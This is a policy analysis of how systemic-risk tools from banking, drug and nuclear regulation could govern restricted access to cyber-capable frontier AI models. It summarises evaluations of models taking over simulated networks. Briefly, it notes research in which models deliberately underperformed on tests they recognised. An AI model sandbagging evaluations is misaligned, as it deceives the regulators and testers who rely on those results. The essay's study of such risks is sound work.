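# Governing concentrated access to dual-use AI with tools from systemic-risk regulation

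## What concentrated access is and why it can be a systemic risk

On 7 April 2026, the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic did not release it to the public because the model could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Instead, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a small group of organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their code before anyone else had a comparable tool.

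Finding security flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both protection and attack. A bank's security team and a criminal trying to break into the bank want much the same help. The companies that build frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time) therefore have to decide who gets which abilities, and in 2026 the US government began to take part in those decisions. The result is concentrated access, in which either a small number of organisations can use a capability that others lack or a few suppliers control everyone's use of it. Banking supervisors, nuclear regulators and medicines agencies have all dealt with activities that are both useful and dangerous, and much of the debate about AI is over which of their tools would work here.

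### What Mythos Preview could do

Most of the first figures on Mythos Preview came from Anthropic. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), collected the main ones. Mythos Preview scored 84 percent on a test of writing attacks against the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2 percent for the previous best model. In Anthropic's trials, it found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, with some in each of the major browsers and operating systems. One bug had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic had not trained the model for this, and says the skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the next developer to build a model that programs equally well may also give it an equal ability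 to attack software, even without intending to.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could finish before April 2025. A cyber range is harder because the model has to chain many steps together across a simulated network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus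 4.6.

The range is an easy target by real-world standards. Nobody defends the network, the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attack starts from a foothold inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but declined to say whether it could successfully attack a well-defended one.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports stronger results for a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, the Glasswing participants had the newer version from the start. AISI's first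 figures therefore understate the capability those organisations had.

Epoch AI also distinguished between finding software flaws and developing exploits, two skills that press coverage tends to conflate. For exploit development, which means writing an attack on a known flaw, it combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The evidence for a similar jump in finding flaws is weaker. Earlier models were already good at it, and when Mythos Preview was used on curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software, the maintainers got one minor flaw and four false alarms. The clearest jump was therefore in exploit development, the skill attackers need most, although defenders also benefit because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

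AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called CAISSI (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). Its closest published comparison is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a Chinese model in July. With their safeguards switched off, the most cyber-capable US models, which the testers did not name, averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps on a test range called The Last Ones. On 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the same models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the range and finished it once in ten tries, but never gained full control in the Chrome test. Four publicly released US and other closed models had also finished the range by then. By the end of July, several models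 could sometimes finish the range, which only Mythos Preview could do in April.

### Selective release from GPT-2 to Mythos 5.2

Developers were withholding models they considered potentially dangerous long before any model could attack a network. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, expected the technology to become useful for disinformation within a year or two. OpenAI planned a "staged release," in which it would publish larger versions one at a time, watch how people used each, and share the model early with selected research partners. It released the full model that November. Starting with GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept the parameters of its strongest models private and sold access to the models over the internet.

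*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, presents the Mythos restrictions as consolidating this practice more than breaking with it. That seems right about the companies' habits. But OpenAI gave up control of GPT-2 when it published the full model, because anyone could then keep a copy, whereas Anthropic has widened access to Mythos several times while keeping control of it.

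Anthropic widened access on 9 June 2026 by putting a model of the same class on general sale, less than three months after it had judged the capability too disruptive for that, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the model on general sale, Fable 5, was the same model as Mythos 5. When Fable users asked about certain dangerous topics, an older and weaker model answered instead. Anthropic lifted some of those blocks for a small group of defenders using Mythos.

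The same arrangement holds in December 2026 for the current versions, which also share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anybody can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos 5.2. Security professionals apply through a programme that has had three access tiers since October (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The tiers set what uses are permitted, based on who the user is and what the use is for. Anthropic added vetted US government security teams on 30 November (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). OpenAI also runs trusted-access schemes for cyber work.

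Anthropic withheld a whole model in April. In December it sells the model to everyone but withholds some of its capabilities. Far fewer people are shut out, but far more now rely on a single company's servers and its judgment about which requests look dangerous.

### Three risks that pull against each other

If many people have a capability like this, some of them will misuse it. Attackers used to need expertise, time and coordination, and Adrian and colleagues expect AI to reduce the need for all three. Attackers have already misused weaker tools. RUSI cites Anthropic's own account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that in late 2025 used a model anyone could buy to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Misuse is also the risk that restricting access handles worst over time, because other developers catch up. On one set of tests in 2026, AISI found that open-weight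 models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, matched closed models released only four or five months earlier. AISI cautioned that this did not guarantee how quickly they would match the latest jump in capability.

If only a few have the capability, the risks change. Those few gain an advantage over everybody else and may abuse it, and what they hold becomes worth stealing. The mildest harm is that defenders go without the capability. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for defending critical infrastructure in the United States, still had no access to Mythos weeks after the announcement, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Outside scrutiny can also suffer. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that AISI for the first time took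 no part in testing a new Anthropic model before release. AISI had supplied the best independent evidence on Mythos Preview, but it needed Anthropic's permission to produce more.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, lists unequal access to advanced models as one way a small group could come to disempower most people. The gap in access could open gradually, as one laboratory or country builds on its lead, or suddenly, as one laboratory's systems begin to improve themselves. It could also open instantly if someone hacks the systems or takes control of them by policy or force. The paper does not estimate how likely any of these routes is, so it is not evidence that restricted access to Mythos would lead to anything close to that outcome. It does show why theft and seizure should be considered alongside exclusive access, because when a capability exists in only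 one place, whoever steals or seizes it gains an advantage over everyone who lacks it.

If many organizations depend on a few suppliers, one failure affects them all, even without an attacker or bad faith. Adrian and colleagues cite the February 2025 outage in TARGET, the euro area's central payment infrastructure, to show how an operational fault can spread to core financial markets. That outage did not involve AI, but they expect AI to add dependencies of the same kind, because banks and the systems that connect them increasingly use a small number of AI and cloud companies. Suppliers can also become unavailable for political reasons. In June 2026, a US order aimed at foreign users led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. By then, each customer's exposure (the harm it would suffer if a given provider, model or piece of software failed, came under attack or became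 unavailable) depended on US government decisions as much as on engineering.

A measure against misuse can make the other two risks worse. In August 2026 Anthropic started building Mythos 5 into other companies' security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly, so a user who receives only a finished patch or an alert poses much less danger. This is a sensible measure against misuse. But suppose a hospital and the firm that writes its software buy protection from two competing vendors, both of which run Mythos in the background. They would think they had two separate lines of defence when both relied on the same model. A kind of flaw that Mythos overlooks would stay open at both, and an order to switch Mythos off would remove this protection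 from both on the same day. Meanwhile, only Anthropic and those it has approved could use the full capability directly.

If the model's parameters were public, nobody could cut the hospital off and no small group would have the capability to itself, but every criminal with enough computing power would have it too.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

Whether any of these dangers counts as systemic depends on the definition, and EU law contains two that do not fit together well.

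The older concept of systemic risk comes from finance. The regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that oversees the financial system as a whole, describes it as a risk of disruption in that system with possible "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". This description doesn't specify how the disruption spreads, but scholars have addressed that question. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites Kaufman and Scott, who emphasized the breakdown of an entire system as opposed to its parts, and Schwarcz, who wrote of "a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets". On this view, whether a bank's failure causes a systemic crisis depends on whether its connections to other institutions or markets spread the losses, rather than on the bank's size.

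The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models (Article 3(65)), meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (Article 3(64)). The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to propagate at scale across the value chain, which means from the model into the products that other firms build with it. The definition therefore includes spread, but a regulator applying it begins by asking how capable a model is, whereas a financial supervisor would begin by asking how institutions are connected.

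Hacker and colleagues object that this contradicts decades of research on systemic risk, in which the interaction between components matters more than the properties of any one of them. A less capable model embedded in critical infrastructure may do more damage when it fails than a more advanced one that few people use. They add that each time a stronger model appears, an older one may drop out of the "most advanced" group and stop counting as a systemic risk, even though it is just as dangerous and just as many firms still use it. They prefer the approach of an earlier EU law, the Digital Services Act, under which online platforms take on extra duties once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of how advanced their technology is.

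Whether a risk meets the definition depends largely on how the word "specific" is read. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings and conclude, with some regret, that the most likely one counts a risk only if the most advanced models make it significantly greater than weaker models do. Cyberattack easily meets that test, given the gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessors. An outage probably doesn't, because a supplier can have one whether its model is state of the art or three years old. The danger of common failure would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, no matter how many hospitals depend on that supplier.

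*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) supplies the best reply to Hacker and colleagues' objection, though it was not written as a response to them. Training establishes a model's capabilities, and every system later built on the model inherits them. Because one model serves many purposes, inspecting a single application does not reveal those capabilities. A regulator who waits to study the interactions will therefore have to examine thousands of products, when the model they share could have been tested before any of them existed. Mythos Preview's offensive capabilities, for example, came from general progress in programming, and no survey of how customers were using earlier Claude models would have revealed them.

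Hacker and colleagues concede that a legislature may reasonably reserve its heaviest duties for the strongest models, because doing so spares small firms, gives everyone a clear line and focuses enforcement where harm is most likely. They object that the drafters wrote this practical choice into the definition of the risk, as though weaker models could not cause it.

The reply works for misuse, because the concern there is what a model enables someone to do, so capability is the right thing to measure and the developer is the right party to measure it. It does little for dependence, which depends on customers and contracts and can't be detected by examining the model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same model and have identical capabilities with the safeguards off. But one is open to the public and the other only to approved organisations, and the harm from losing each would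 be quite different. For concentrated access, the financial meaning of systemic risk is therefore more useful. It is the risk that a failure or attack spreads through shared connections and disrupts a whole system.

The two connections between institutions that matter in practice are shared software and shared AI suppliers. Adrian and colleagues argue that AI threatens financial stability less through new kinds of attack than through scale, since an attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used program can strike every institution that runs it at about the same time. Restricting access to a model can slow attacks through shared software, at least until comparable models appear, but it doesn't reduce institutions' reliance on the same AI suppliers.

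### What regulators learned in 2008

Financial regulators describe this difference by distinguishing microprudential rules, which keep a single institution safe, from macroprudential rules, which limit the risks that build up across all institutions. Before the 2008 crisis, bank supervision was mostly microprudential. Supervisors checked whether each bank had enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first, to cover the risks on its own books. Securities made from American mortgages had high credit ratings, so the rules treated them as fairly safe at each bank that held them. But many banks held them and had bought them with short-term loans that they had to keep renewing. When house prices fell and lenders grew nervous, the banks all needed to sell at once. Each sale made the seller safer but lowered the price of the securities that other banks still held.

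That was common exposure, where the same thing hurts many institutions. Contagion, where one institution's failure brings down the next, followed in September. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on the 15th. A day later, the Reserve Primary Fund, which had lent to Lehman and which savers treated as about as safe as a bank account, could no longer pay back a full dollar for each dollar invested. Investors then pulled money out of other funds too, including ones that had lent Lehman nothing. A supervisor checking the books of one of those funds would have found little wrong. After the crisis, governments and central banks added macroprudential rules, including extra capital requirements for the banks whose failure would do the most damage to others.

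The lesson applies readily to AI. Suppose a supervisor tells every bank to check its code with the strongest model on the market. This is good advice for any one bank, but if they all buy the same model, they end up with the same blind spots and the same outages. No bank can discover this from its own records, because it does not know what the others bought. Detecting the problem requires someone who can see across all the banks, and the EU AI Act does not yet provide much oversight of that kind. Its main duties for models with systemic risk fall on each provider separately. Hacker and colleagues cite two earlier analyses, by Keller and colleagues and by Kutterer, which found that the Act still treats risk mostly at the level of the single firm or sector.

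## Deciding which models and companies are covered

Rules that apply only to the most important or most dangerous companies need a list of those companies. Designation is the official decision to put a company or a model on such a list. Financial regulators pick out the world's most important banks with a formula, which has produced a list every year since 2011. For other American financial companies, a council of officials considers each case separately, and it has designated none for more than a decade.

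### How regulators score a bank

The formula is in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, part of the standards that national bank supervisors apply. It measures how much damage a bank's failure would do to the global financial system and the wider economy. By design, it excludes how likely the bank is to fail, so a careful bank scores as high as a reckless one with the same business.

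Each year supervisors collect figures from a sample built around the 75 largest banks. The figures fall into five categories, each worth 20 percent of the score:

- size
- activity across borders
- interconnectedness, mainly what the bank owes other financial firms and what they owe it
- substitutability, meaning how hard it would be for others to take over services such as payments
- complexity, which includes derivatives and assets that are hard to value

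Supervisors score each bank on thirteen indicators. For each one, they divide the bank's figure by the sample total and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 3 percent of the total gets 300 points. They average the indicator scores within each category, with a few weighted less than others, and then average the five category scores.

An earlier version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* calculates the score of a hypothetical bank. The bank gets 250 points for size, 208 for interconnectedness, 392 for complexity, 63 for cross-border activity and 837 for substitutability. The substitutability score is high mostly because the bank holds a fifth of all client assets in the custody of the sample's banks. The Committee caps that category at 500 points because it found that the category raised the scores of banks dominant in payments and custody more than intended. The cap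 lowers the bank's final score from 350 to 283.

Under the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a bank that reaches 130 points is on the list and must hold extra capital, set as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets: 1 percent from 130 points, 1.5 from 230, 2 from 330, 2.5 from 430 and 3.5 from 530. The imaginary bank must hold 1.5 percent, and would have to hold 2 percent without the cap. The 2026 list has 29 banks, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (第一财经, *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布*, 2026). JPMorgan Chase is the only bank at 2.5 percent. No bank is at 3.5 percent, a level meant to discourage the largest banks from growing into it.

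Supervisors can overrule the formula, but the Committee expects them to do so rarely and to document their reasons. The Committee publishes the cut-off, the sample totals and the banks' figures, so a bank can work out its own score and see what it would have to sell to lower that score.

### The American council and its empty list

Companies other than banks can also threaten the financial system. The US government had to rescue the insurer American International Group (AIG) in September 2008, and two years later Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), chaired by the Treasury secretary. FSOC can designate a financial company that is not a bank for supervision by the Federal Reserve. It designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, but none of them is still designated: AIG, Prudential, MetLife and GE Capital, the financing arm of General Electric (Sullivan & Cromwell,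 2026).

MetLife, a life insurer, sued, and in 2016 a federal district court struck down its designation. FSOC had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, and the court found that FSOC had dropped this step without explaining why. The court also held that FSOC should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. FSOC appealed, then gave up the appeal after a change of administration. The Basel formula deliberately leaves out the likelihood of failure, much as FSOC did here.

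GE Capital sold most of its lending businesses, and FSOC removed its designation as systemically important in 2016. An opinion piece in GlobalCapital called designation so punitive that GE Capital remade its whole business model to avoid it. Selling the businesses looks like evasion, but it is also roughly what a regulator would hope for, since GE Capital could no longer do as much damage by failing. An AI company could also shed customers and become less important to the economy, but it would still have the dangerous model.

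FSOC's guidance has changed with the party in power. In March 2026, FSOC proposed returning to its 2019 approach of looking at activities before companies. It would first search for a product or practice that could threaten financial stability and ask the existing regulators to deal with it. It would consider designating a company only if that failed, and would then have to show that the benefits justified the costs and assess how likely the company was to get into distress. A company under review would also get a chance to fix the problem, and FSOC would expect material risks to be gone within 180 days. One argument for starting with activities is that designating a single insurer is unfair to it, because its rivals can go on selling the same product without the extra costs.

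FSOC was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of its meeting. The title of American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* describes the proposal's likely effect. But the bar may not be the only reason no company is designated. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a council of federal inspectors general, found that FSOC's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required a meeting every quarter. FSOC explained the gap by saying that it had not selected any company for designation. For the last months of that period the looser 2023 guidance applied, which required neither a cost-benefit analysis nor an estimate of the likelihood of distress. The auditors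 noted that other FSOC committees kept monitoring risks throughout.

A government that designates an AI company by name should expect a lawsuit like the one MetLife brought against its designation as systemically important. The district court alone took more than a year to decide that case, which is long enough for the AI model at issue to become obsolete.

### Four triggers for AI

The EU's AI Act identifies general-purpose models that pose systemic risk mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers). The provider can challenge this presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, partly based on how many businesses use it. This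 gives the Commission some room to consider dependence on a model, which the computing threshold doesn't measure.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put the heaviest duties on developers that have both trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue condition spares small companies, for which compliance would be a large expense. In California, a developer that meets only the computing condition still has some duties, including reporting serious safety incidents.

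In the United States, Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above the threshold, after consulting other officials. These models become "covered frontier models", which their developers may voluntarily give the government to examine before release. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was very good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not be covered.

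The remaining trigger, so far only a proposal, comes from Mehta (2026). *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions", modelled on the Basel list. A laboratory would qualify if its failure or compromise would have effects across the AI ecosystem because of its capabilities, its concentration of computing power or the use of its models in other products. The label would apply to the laboratory's overall footprint rather than to any one model, and would increase the safety buffers it had to hold. Mehta gives no formula for the tier and concedes that nobody yet has the measurements for one. Regulators needed decades of reporting by banks before they could measure how closely banks were connected.

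### What a footprint score would look like

Suppose a regulator applied the Basel method anyway, with five invented indicators of equal weight. An imaginary large developer has the following shares:

| Indicator | Share of the total for all developers |
|---|---|
| Computing power for training and running models | 40% |
| Customers outside the home country | 30% |
| Other companies' products built on its models | 20% |
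| AI agents with access to customers' systems | 10% |
| Critical services with no quick replacement for its models | 50% |

The shares add up to 150 percent. Divided by five, that makes 30 percent, or 3,000 points.

That score is far above any bank's, mainly because there are so few developers. If 75 banks were all alike, each would score 133 points, so Basel's cut-off of 130 selects banks of roughly average importance or more from a sample of very large banks. Five identical AI developers would score 2,000 each. A regulator would have to choose a new cut-off, though with so few companies it could probably write the list by hand. It should also drop the 500-point cap on the last indicator, which would lower the developer's score to 2,100 by discounting customers who would have nowhere else to go.

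A laboratory might have forty people, half a percent of the computing power, no customers and one unreleased model that can break into company networks as well as Mythos Preview could. It would get 50 points on one indicator and none on the other four, for a score of 10.

The Basel method measures the harm a bank's failure would cause, so it correctly gives a low score to a laboratory whose bankruptcy would do little harm. But while banks do most of their damage by failing, a model can do its worst damage while working perfectly for whoever stole it. Supervisors' power to overrule the formula would not naturally help, because the Basel Committee tells them to base that judgment on the effects of a bank's distress or failure too.

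Market shares also don't show growth that all firms share. According to the Basel Committee, the total exposures of the banks in its sample rose from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024. A bank that grew at the same pace became 69 percent larger, but its score for size stayed the same. Similarly, if all the leading AI developers doubled their customers' dependence on them in a year, their scores wouldn't change.

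### How the triggers hold up

Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms alone halved the computing needed to train image classifiers about every nine months. If the same rate held for general-purpose models, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations to reach would take a quarter of that eighteen months later, and a new model could have it without triggering the EU's presumption.

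The same gains improve the largest developers' models too, so Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to reach most new capabilities first. This is the best argument for a computing threshold. Developers can also estimate how much computing power they will use before training begins. A computing threshold therefore helps regulators see where a new danger is likely to appear, but it is poor at tracking that danger once cheaper models pose it too. Adding a revenue condition makes tracking harder, because developers who arrive late and spend little are the least likely to have $500 million in sales.

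Specialised models are harder to cover. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could play a part in developing bioweapons. The EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so lowering it would not cover such a tool. A test of the model's capabilities would work however little computation its training took, provided it tested biological capabilities.

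**Saturated benchmarks.** A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to full marks, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Handwritten digit recognition was an early example, with programs passing 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. Cyber tests are saturating much faster. In April 2026, only Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, but by the end of July four publicly released models had also finished it.

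If a regulator had set its threshold at finishing that range, it would have designated one model in April and at least five by July. Designating them all would be right if finishing the range marks a dangerous level of skill. But the regulator could not use the range to single out a model far more dangerous than those five, because the range ends at step 32, whereas computing and revenue have no maximum. The executive order tells agencies to develop and maintain their benchmark, so they can add harder tests. They would then need to set a new threshold that matched the old one, and few outsiders could check that they had, because the test is classified.

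Banks have gamed the Basel score. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that banks shrank their positions, particularly in derivatives, around the end of the year, when supervisors take the measurements. The Committee's research attributed about half of the year-end contraction it observed to window dressing. Finadium's *Basel Committee consults on G-SIB window dressing* describes the Committee's proposal to use averages over the whole year instead.

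A developer can also avoid a fixed computing threshold by stopping training just short of it. Mehta would adjust thresholds as the field changes, so that developers could not easily time their releases around them. Revenue is harder to disguise, but a revenue threshold would miss a start-up that has raised billions and sold nothing. Developers cannot train a model on the questions in a classified test, because they haven't seen them, but the model could still spoil the result by deliberately doing badly. Mehta cites research in which models did this on tests they recognised. A developer can also avoid designation by never submitting its model, because the federal scheme is voluntary.

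A company's footprint is probably the hardest of these to fake, because reducing it means giving up customers, as GE Capital did. Regulators would also need to score each developer's corporate group as a whole, as Basel does for banks. Otherwise a developer could split its business among subsidiaries and keep each one under the cut-off.

A small increase in computing power sometimes brings a large improvement in what a model can do. Pilz and colleagues give the harmless example of three-digit addition, but Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software also emerged without Anthropic training for it. A regulator who tracked computing power would have known that a large model was coming without knowing that it could take over a network.

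Scores for companies are slower still. The bank list of November 2026 rests on figures from the end of 2025. In 2026, Anthropic went from withholding Mythos Preview to selling a model of the same class to the public in only two months. Mehta would shorten the measuring period to weeks or a few quarters and add an immediate trigger, so that controls tighten as soon as a model crosses a threshold on a dangerous-capability test. This is sensible, but it implies that a footprint score isn't enough on its own. Of the four triggers, only a capability test can detect a jump in capability, and it does so in time only if someone runs it before the model is in use.

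### Listing firms and listing models

A list of firms works better against dependence. It covers everything a company runs, including older models that thousands of hospitals and banks still use. It also lets a regulator require things only a company can do, such as guarding against theft or keeping its services online. Financial regulators in the EU and the UK already keep such a list of the technology suppliers that banks rely on most. However, it misses small laboratories with, say, forty people. It also does little about an open-weight model after release, because people unknown to the regulator can run their own copies.

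A list of models works better against misuse, because it can include a dangerous model regardless of who built it or how few people use it. It doesn't show what would happen if an ordinary model disappeared, and it doesn't separate Fable 5.2 from Mythos 5.2, because they share one underlying model.

Regulating activities, the approach FSOC prefers, could cover some of what both lists miss. For instance, a government could regulate the business of selling working cyberattacks to security teams and apply the same rules to every seller and every model. The forty-person laboratory would come under those rules with its first sale. The rules would not cover it before then, even though someone might already want to steal its model. FSOC can also refer a risky activity to a regulator that already supervises the companies involved, but the United States has no such regulator for AI.

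Governments that worry about both misuse and dependence will therefore need two lists, one of models to address misuse and one of firms to address dependence. Mythos would be on the list of models and Anthropic on the list of firms. The forty-person laboratory's model belongs only on the list of models, and a popular supplier whose models are two years behind belongs only on the list of firms.

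## Licensing and government review before release

The strictest measure a government can apply to a model on its list is to forbid its release without a licence. A licence has five parts: permission in advance, a standard to meet, evidence from the applicant that it meets the standard, conditions on what the holder may do, and a power to revoke the permission. No American law requires a licence to release an AI model, but in June 2026 OpenAI held back the general release of a model at the government's request, which critics call de facto licensing.

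### Registration, notification and audit

Three states have laws on frontier models, and none requires developers to get permission before releasing one. New York uses registration to identify developers. It has opened its register to large developers ahead of 1 January 2027, when its RAISE Act takes effect (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

California's SB 53 relies on notification. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The developer must also tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Illinois goes further by requiring an independent auditor to examine each large developer every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison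 Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Under a licensing requirement, a product stays off the market until the regulator approves it. The three state laws instead allow a developer to release its model on the day it publishes its report, even if nobody in the state government has read it.

Under a 1938 American law, a manufacturer sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly asked for more data, which stopped the application from taking effect, and in the meantime doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that a new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, and also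 required manufacturers to show that their drugs worked.

### What a reactor or a medicine has to prove

A company that wants to build a nuclear power plant in the United States must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. Much of the evidence comes from analyzing a list of possible accidents. In one, a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. The applicant must show by calculation that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Above that temperature, the metal reacts quickly with steam and turns brittle. Engineers can do this calculation because they have tested the metal in furnaces and because the finished plant has to match the drawings.

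Licensing a nuclear reactor takes years. Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008 to build two reactors at its Vogtle site in Georgia and got its licence in February 2012. The first reactor entered commercial service in July 2023, after long construction delays.

A drug company has to show that its drug works and that the benefits outweigh the risks. It usually tests the drug on 20 to 100 people, then on several hundred, and finally on 300 to 3,000 people over one to four years. The FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug application about ten months after accepting it for review.

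A drug trial counts as evidence because its results limit how common a side effect is likely to be. Suppose 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers liver failure. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 1 in 1,000. The regulator can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below that. The inference works because the tablets on sale are chemically the same as those in the trial and later patients are reasonably similar to the volunteers.

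Suppose a tester sends a model 3,000 harmful requests and its safeguards block them all. The same formula gives the same figure, but it applies only to requests like those the tester sent. An attacker keeps rewording a request until one version gets through, and can then share that wording with everyone else. AI models also change much faster than drugs do. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months, and customers can give an unchanged model new abilities by connecting it to new tools. There is also no good list of accidents to work through. A list based on what the developer intended could easily have left out Mythos Preview's unplanned skill at attacking software.

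Reactor regulators did not start with a complete list of possible accidents either. Safety analysis had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a licensed plant, involved a stuck valve that let cooling water escape. In 1950, American advisers had little operating experience to go on, so they relied on distance instead of proof of safety. Their rule of thumb was to keep the public outside a radius, in miles, of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. That is about 17 miles for a large modern reactor of 3 million kilowatts.

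A regulator can therefore license without proof, provided it has some crude margin of safety to use instead. For AI, the closest equivalent to distance is restricted access, which becomes less useful as other developers catch up. A ten-month review of Mythos Preview, starting on the day it was announced, would have ended in February 2027, more than six months after publicly released models had also finished AISI's simulated company network.

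Revoking approval should work better for AI than for medicines. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone within hours, whereas patients may still have pills at home after a drug is withdrawn. A regulator could also get decent evidence about the laboratory, for example by hiring people to try to steal the model's parameters. A licence to operate a frontier laboratory would therefore be based on stronger evidence than a certificate that a particular model is safe.

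### Executive Order 14409 step by step

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of covered frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives 1 August as the deadline for agencies to design the process.

The first step is to decide, based on the classified benchmark, whether a model is covered. According to the Federal Register, a developer can ask for this decision while the model is under development. It can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, subject to protections for its trade secrets and against leaks by insiders. Finally, the developer and the government work together to choose "trusted partners" who get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

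The 30 days come before release to those partners, although many press reports described them as a review before release to the public. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a critical legal analysis, points out that this matters because the order doesn't define a trusted partner, limit how long the partner stage can last or set terms for anyone else's access. The government and a developer could in principle restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. The initial period was a major sticking point with the industry, and the White House cut it from a planned 90 days to 30.

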